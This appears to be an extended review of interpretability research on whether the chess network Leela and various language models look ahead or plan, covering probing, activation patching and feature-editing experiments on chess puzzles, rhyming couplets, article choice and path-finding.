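A critic in the discussion under Jenner's post argued that all these results fit a network that recognises multi-move patterns. Such a network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It then learns that the combination fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

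A network like this also needs information about whether h4 is available. If researchers corrupt the activations on h4, the network loses that information and no longer outputs the knight move. The critic concluded that Jenner and colleagues' methods can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information on the same squares. On this view, the distinction depends on how the information got there. A network that looks ahead applies a general procedure, whereas a pattern recogniser must have been trained on enough examples of each pattern and its exceptions.

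Jenner replied that the two lie on a spectrum. A network might learn the combination only for these exact squares, or it might also recognise the mirror image on the other side of the board. It might learn that the pawn on h7 is in effect pinned, so other pieces can also capture on g6. Further steps like these lead gradually to a very general algorithm. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads as mechanisms shared across a broad range of positions.

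The critic answered that the objection doesn't need a sharp boundary, only a part of Jenner's spectrum that is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the published results. That seems right for the patching result on h4, but less convincing for the rook, bishop and knight heads, which apply the same piece movements to a piece that hasn't arrived yet. The critic accepts that the network has general circuits for working out which squares a piece can reach, and a pattern recogniser built on such circuits is already some distance from the pattern-recognition end of the spectrum.

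The objection also covers two questions. One is whether the network represents the rook's move to h4 and uses it, and the other is how the network came up with the move. A memorised pattern that includes "and then the rook goes to h4" is still a represented plan, just as a route from a lookup table is. If that is what Leela has, Jenner and colleagues are right about look-ahead in their modest sense, and the critic is right that no calculation took place. But the activations on h4 might represent only that the square is free and within the rook's reach. The missing edit would help distinguish these possibilities. If researchers could write in a different third move and Leela then chose the first move that prepares it, information about whether the rook can reach h4 would no longer be enough to explain the result.

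### A test with composed problems

The critic later ran an experiment using Leela's second output, an estimate of its chances of winning. If the network plays the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, this estimate should also be high. The test used 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move, about two thirds of them forced mates. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games.

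Leela picked the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% in the mates it solved, however long the mate was, and about 30% in those it missed. It also solved long mates more often than short ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a player who calculates. When the player to move was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even though Leela had chosen the winning move. The critic took this as evidence that Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition, but granted that look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

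Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, which the filter with the weaker network was meant to prevent. He agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but he did not agree that the test had ruled out a larger role.

The test is good evidence against deep calculation but weaker evidence against the paper's claim, because a network that looks three moves ahead would not reach the end of a mate in eight either. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions on the filtered puzzles, measuring the network's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of the best move. The results were similar, so in those positions the activations on the third move's square contribute to the network's estimate that it is winning.

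### What would tell a pattern from a calculation

Both sides treat generalisation as the test that would settle the dispute. The critic proposed a thought experiment in which a model learns two tasks, choosing the best move and predicting whether there is a forced mate. The experimenter removes one tactical motif from the mate data but leaves it in the move data. A model that looks ahead could still detect the mate by playing the moves through internally, while one that relies on patterns should miss it because it has never seen that motif linked to a mate. Jenner expected the model to succeed if the motif was narrow, but he was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He also thought success would depend on how much of the network the two tasks share.

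In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a related experiment on a different network, a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that they trained to copy the moves of Stockfish, a conventional engine. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. The network's first choice matched Stockfish's on 67.7% of puzzles with such positions and 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. It completed the whole solution on 54.7% of the puzzles with such positions and 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

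The small drop shows that the network doesn't need to have seen the exact mix of pieces. But a third queen moves like the first two, and most of the patterns around it would be familiar. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network made legal moves 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. This result is also ambiguous, because a network that looked ahead correctly would also play badly if it couldn't judge the strange positions at the end of each line.

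A closer test would remove a tactical motif instead of a mix of pieces. One could train two copies of a network, leaving out of one copy's training data every position in which a bishop drops back to block a mating check, and compare them on puzzles where this defence matters. The copy trained without these positions would still have seen bishops retreat and block other checks. If it avoided the knight sacrifice whenever the bishop could block, it would have combined things it learned separately. Repeating the test with broader motifs would show how far along Jenner's spectrum the network is.

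Whether the two explanations differ in kind depends on the length of the combination. For three moves, a flexible pattern built from general facts about piece movement does much the same thing as a short calculation, so it is hard to say how the explanations differ. They do differ for long combinations, because the number of possible patterns grows so fast that a network can't have seen most of them, while a general procedure needs only more steps. But Leela has 15 layers and can take only a limited number of steps in one pass, so it would fail on long enough combinations even if it calculated the short ones. Those failures therefore can't show how it handles the short ones.

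### Longer lines and two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. The paper claims that the network considers moves up to the seventh, but the evidence for the seventh move itself is therefore weak.

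Cruz also sorted the puzzles by their target squares. In puzzles labeled 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In 123 puzzles, all three squares differ. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles and less in the others, and no single head mattered much in 123 puzzles. Within the 112 group, L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in mate.

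In longer puzzles, L12H12 responded to the same pattern, two moves on one square followed by a move elsewhere, whether it occurred at moves 1 to 3 or later in the line. Both sides of the dispute can use this finding. The mechanism works at several depths, so it is more general than a memorised position, but it is less general than a procedure for looking ahead because it needs a particular pattern. Cruz describes it as general pattern matching across time, and says his results can't determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

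Cruz's most interesting experiment concerns search. He collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, between which Leela was about evenly split. Patching the target square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of A, and vice versa. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines.

The results support the claim that the network represents both lines, but they don't show that it compares them. Leela's probabilities sum to one, so anything that weakens B makes A more likely. Two independent pattern detectors, each raising the probability of its own first move, would produce the same result. Cruz's other findings are consistent with this explanation, since L12H12 seemed to carry information separately within each line when both had the 112 shape. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*,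 broke a newer Leela network down into interpretable features and likewise found that the computations behind different candidate moves run largely in parallel.

Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test that addresses the same issue. In a few positions where either of two first moves led to mate, disrupting one of them left Leela's estimated chance of winning high. Disrupting both lowered the estimate by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Either mate seemed to be enough to keep the estimate high. This is consistent with a player having found both mates, but also with a detector that responds to any mating pattern.

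### Right moves that the network abandons

The work discussed so far concerns puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles in which an intermediate layer has the correct move but the final output doesn't. To identify the preferred move after each layer, the researchers switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the network's output stage. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters but selected puzzles with a wrong final move, and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

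With so many layers, the right move will rank first in some of them by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target again stood out in the middle layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

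A more direct test used forgotten puzzles in which patching showed signs of look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of these puzzles, removing the one weight was enough to take the right move out of first place. In those cases, the information that L12H12 carries back from the third move had put the right move first, and the last layer then ranked a different move above it.

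In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspect that the network has learned to favor safe play, which works well in most games. To test this, they pushed the activations after layer 13 in a direction that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

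That edit is evidence for the safety explanation, but its effect wasn't very specific. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Bold moves tend to be correct in puzzles, as the paper acknowledges, and a bolder network will solve more of them for that reason alone. Edits in random directions helped less, so the choice of direction mattered.

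The training objective doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. When the network evaluated the positions after the right move and after the move it had played, it also estimated better winning chances for the right move in 97% of cases.

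These puzzles show that a network can look ahead, and be influenced by the result, without playing the right move. In one, removing the L12H12 weight cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. That is a large effect in log odds, but the network would have played a different move even with the weight intact. The pin study had a similar gap between an edit's measured effect and the move the network recommended. To show that look-ahead decides a move, researchers have to report how often an intervention changes the network's first choice.

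We also can't conclude that Leela never represented a mate just because it missed it. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the newer network gave a mate in one only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace this to features that overrate the importance of defending a pawn. The low estimates in the critic's composed problems might have a similar cause, if a learned preference for material outweighed a mate that the network had partly represented, but nobody has checked those problems layer by layer.

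None of this answers the pattern objection, because the evidence from the forgotten puzzles relies on the same look-ahead tests. If L12H12 serves a library of sacrificial patterns, the result could also be explained by a pattern detector that favors a sacrifice and a last layer that suppresses it because similar-looking sacrifices often fail. The intermediate move was correct, but the network may not have computed why it works.

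## Language models: future words that can be read but are often not used

Leela picks a move in one pass through its layers, whereas a language model runs once for every token it writes and can draw each time on the whole prompt and everything it has written so far. Researchers can often use a model's activations to predict some of the words it will write later, but they have less often checked whether the model uses the information that makes the prediction possible.

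### Predicting the animal before the story

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes with one hidden layer on the activations that a model computes for a prompt, before it starts to respond. They tested whether the probes could predict six properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a short story, and whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would be right. The probes did better than chance on all six in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

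Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction of this sort as "response planning", though they leave open whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Each model in their study always wrote its most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined the response, just as the board determines the moves of a deterministic Sokoban agent. A question about why oceans matter gets a longer answer than a question about a date, and a probe can predict this by detecting the kind of question. The probe for right and wrong answers is an even clearer example of how prediction can succeed without planning. It can learn which questions are hard for a model, but a model that gets a hard question wrong has not planned to do so. For properties like these, a classifier trained on the prompt text would be a better baseline than random guessing.

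Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response, up to the word before the animal's name. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They take this to mean that the model first sketches its response, then attends to local wording, and finally returns to the overall goal. But they had trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so the probes may have done worse in the middle because activations look different there. Accuracy may have risen near the end because the text by then contains hints, since an animal that has just swooped down is probably a bird.

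### Replacing everything at the last token

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to write one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the responses with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe's macro F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Guessing at random among four equally common animals would give about 0.25.

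They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the second prompt's last-token activations, in all layers at once, into the run on the first prompt and let the model continue. This replaced everything the probe could have read. If the choice of animal depended on that information, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the story. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the original animal stayed in more than 70%. The copied activations had the most effect in Llama-3-8B, but even there the effect was small.

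The few successes may not reflect the copied content either. If the edit only disturbed the model and made it switch at random to one of the other three common animals, one in three switches would produce the second prompt's animal. The published results are consistent with that explanation, since fewer than 10% of edits succeeded and fewer than 30% caused any change.

Hanna and Ameisen point out that several features may contribute to the choice of animal, in which case researchers would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. Some of these features could be at earlier positions in the prompt. The experiment changed only the last token, so the model could still have used them through attention. The result shows that the representation the probe found has little influence on the choice, but it doesn't rule out a plan for the animal somewhere in the prompt.

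Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the task meets their backward condition, which requires the earlier words to prepare for the planned word. One response describes "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so the model could have selected "fox" only when it reached that word.

### A rhyme at the end of the line

Rhyming couplets are a better test because the first line restricts a word that comes much later. Ma and Rui probed and patched models from three open-weight families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Given a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might end the second line with "night".

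They trained probes on the line break, the token that ends the first line, to predict the last word of the second line, which comes eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, these probes were clearly more accurate than probes on the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

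As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text. These probes did worse the further ahead the target token was, and at eight tokens they were no better than a predictor that uses only token frequency. A word that far ahead is therefore unusually easy to predict from the activations at a couplet's line break. But this doesn't show that the model has already worked out the word, because ordinary text rarely restricts a later word as tightly as a rhyme does. Ma and Rui also probed the last word of the first line, and those probes did best in early layers, where the activations mostly identify the word itself. Much of the prediction may therefore require only the word to rhyme with.

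To find out what the models use, they took pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations at a single position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the results for four of the 14 models when activations from all layers are copied at once.

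| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The two prompts are identical up to the last word of the first line, so replacing all activations at that word is equivalent to running the model on the other prompt. The middle column therefore only shows how often the model rhymes. Patching the line break has most of this effect in Gemma-3-27B, but in the other 13 models it produces the new rhyme in at most 7% of lines.

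Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where the new rhyme appeared in 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to have an effect. This timing is evidence that the model normally uses the line break, and that the patch did not just activate an otherwise unused pathway. If the later layers still took the rhyme from the last word, patching that word in those layers would have kept working.

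In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme at every layer. Even in late layers, where the line break already held information about the original rhyme, the output followed the patched word. The models therefore use the rhyme, but they read it from the word that defines it, and the probe at the line break finds a copy that hardly affects the output.

The experiment shows where a model reads the rhyme from, but not whether the model has chosen a rhyming word early. The activations at the last word could contain only its sound or also a rhyme that the model has already picked, and patching replaces both. The same problem applies to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, because any word that rhymes with "fear" counts as a success. The prompts that Ma and Rui list also supply the first three words of the second line, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would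 have begun the line differently for a different rhyme.

### Five attention heads and five pairs of prompts

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching a single head had no effect, and patching the three that attend most strongly to the last word had almost none. Patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

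In a stricter test, Ma and Rui isolated the path through these heads. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted only these outputs into a fresh run on the original prompt. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads never produced the new rhyme.

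The main weakness of the patching results is that they all come from only five pairs of prompts, each run 20 times. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. If a model can use the line break for some couplets and not for others, finding no effect in five pairs would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that uses it for up to 45% of couplets (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

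Ma and Rui partly make up for this with a second experiment on the largest model in each family. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged the model's activations over 100 prompts. They then added the difference between two rhymes' averages while the model completed new prompts. Adding it at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B between layers 30 and 40, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* used the same kind of edit and also found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

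### "Rabbit" or "habit"

The best-known evidence for a planned word comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Nainani and colleagues describe the experiment, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model's second line ended in "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended in "a powerful habit".

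These features stand for particular words, so the experiment comes closer to editing a chosen rhyme than Ma and Rui's does. But the edit in this example only removed a word, and "grab it" has few good rhymes. A model that can't use "rabbit" will probably end up with "habit", much as a Sokoban agent kept off the short path takes the long one. The change from "starving" to "powerful" is better evidence of a plan because it comes before the rhyme. If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, we would expect the earlier words to stay the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it.

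Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They tested for planning features and found none for "habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word itself, along with features that respond to its sounds or to compulsion, as in "had to grab". They conclude that the model improvised, though their method can only find plans that its features capture, so it might have missed one. Both models produced a proper couplet, and a reader couldn't have told from the text which one had planned its rhyme.

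### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence of planning comes from the choice between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models 458 prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

The researchers searched the activations at "is" for features that promote the coming noun or respond mainly to it. Where a model had chosen correctly, they set these features to zero, and "an" became less likely. Where it had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. Zeroing random features also did harm occasionally, but amplifying random features did not help, so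 disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the improvement from amplifying the noun features.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether features for nouns such as "accountant" raise the score for "an" directly. They amplified these features again while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks every indirect path through them. The effect became much weaker, and the edit now did harm as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must pass through later features, such as those that promote "an". When they amplified the noun features in unrelated stories, the noun often appeared, but seldom directly after an article.

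Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression spanning several tokens. In it, some of a group of animals leave and the model has to write how many remain, choosing "is" before "1" and "are" before larger numbers. "Is 1 dog left" is hardly a stock expression, yet the features for the number affected the verb in much the same way. Smaller models often wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb.

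These tasks have only two possible outcomes, so a model disrupted by the intervention could produce the expected one by accident. Hanna and Ameisen also ran a small experiment in Chinese, where a counted noun needs a particular measure word, like "head" in "four head of cattle". They wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, which made an accidental match unlikely. They then suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and amplified those for another's. The share of cases in which the model wrote the other noun's measure word rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. Blocking the indirect paths roughly halved the effect.

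All of these plans are very short, since the planned noun comes directly or almost directly after the word it influences. The prompt also describes an accountant, so an "accountant" feature may represent the meaning of the text so far as well as the word to come. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features seem to represent the word in general, not only when the model is about to write it. Their definition doesn't require the current meaning and the future word to be represented separately, but the task can't settle whether the model represents its own future output as such.

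### Changing a rhyme without preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen got more mixed results when they looked for longer plans in couplets. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. At the end of each line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the two largest models they edited, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40% of the second lines then had the new rhyme. The larger one rhymes only about 60% of the time without any edit, so the effect is substantial and satisfies the forward condition.

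The words before the rhyme changed too, and in these two models they changed more than when the model sampled words according to their probabilities. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the second line written under the edit and from the one written without it, then had the edited model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones did.

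The edit changed only a sound, and preparing for a sound is hard without choosing a word. The word "an" can't come right before "baker", but a line that begins "A love that grows" can end in almost any sound. The result suggests that these models had not chosen a rhyming word by the time the first line ended. It is weaker evidence that they can't prepare for a word once they have chosen one.

Hanna and Ameisen traced a mechanism that fits this reading. A larger Qwen-3 model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the rhyme features are. When the researchers amplified the end-of-line signal early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and one wrote "Beneath the gray lay stray". This agrees with Ma and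 Rui's finding that Qwen3 models take the rhyme from the first line when they need it.

In a few couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted a word before the model wrote the phrase leading up to it, such as "night" before "in the night". They amplified such features in story fragments and checked whether the model wrote the word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs met all three conditions.

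### Code, and paths not taken

Nainani and colleagues applied the same test to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not clearly classify the rest. In one planned case, the task was to sort pairs by their second value, which the model's program selects with the index 1 because Python counts from 0. When the researchers suppressed features for the coming "1", the model closed the bracket early and left out the instruction to sort by that value.

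The edit did change the code leading up to the "1". But the prompt asks for sorting by the second value, and a feature that promotes "1" might represent this requirement. If so, the edit removed part of the instructions from the model's representation of the prompt, which would explain the shorter program even if the model had no plan.

A model might also represent continuations that it never writes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find a path between two nodes of a graph. The prompt listed the graph's connections in random order. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. They compressed the model's activations on the prompt into short codes, did the same for the paths, and estimated the mutual information between the prompt codes and the path codes.

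When the model had written one correct path, its activations still contained information about the other. On short paths, they shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy, and 6.3 times as much in a model trained to predict several tokens at once. On longer paths, the ratios fell to 1.5 and 1.8. Copying the prompt would not explain this, because the prompt also contains the decoy. But a model that works backwards from the goal would reach both correct paths even if it never compared them. Sion, whose probe found no clear sign of a rejected path in Gemma-4, adds that the activations might encode only how the nodes are connected. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their results also can't show whether the unused path affects the model's choice.

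### Size and training

In the Qwen-3 models, planning increased with size, so these experiments may underestimate what larger models do. But size alone does not explain the differences, because the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B but not in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model Ma and Rui tested. They don't know which difference in design or training is responsible. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so it is also a poor guide to current models.

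Hanna and Ameisen suggest that how a model is trained may affect whether it plans. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each next token in an existing text. If it fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", it gets one token wrong, and the text then supplies "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistake, so this training should favor planning more strongly. Researchers could test this by patching the line break in copies of one model saved before and during such training, using many more than five pairs of couplets. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, the line break should begin to affect the rhyme as training goes on, and the words before the rhyme should begin to lead up to it.
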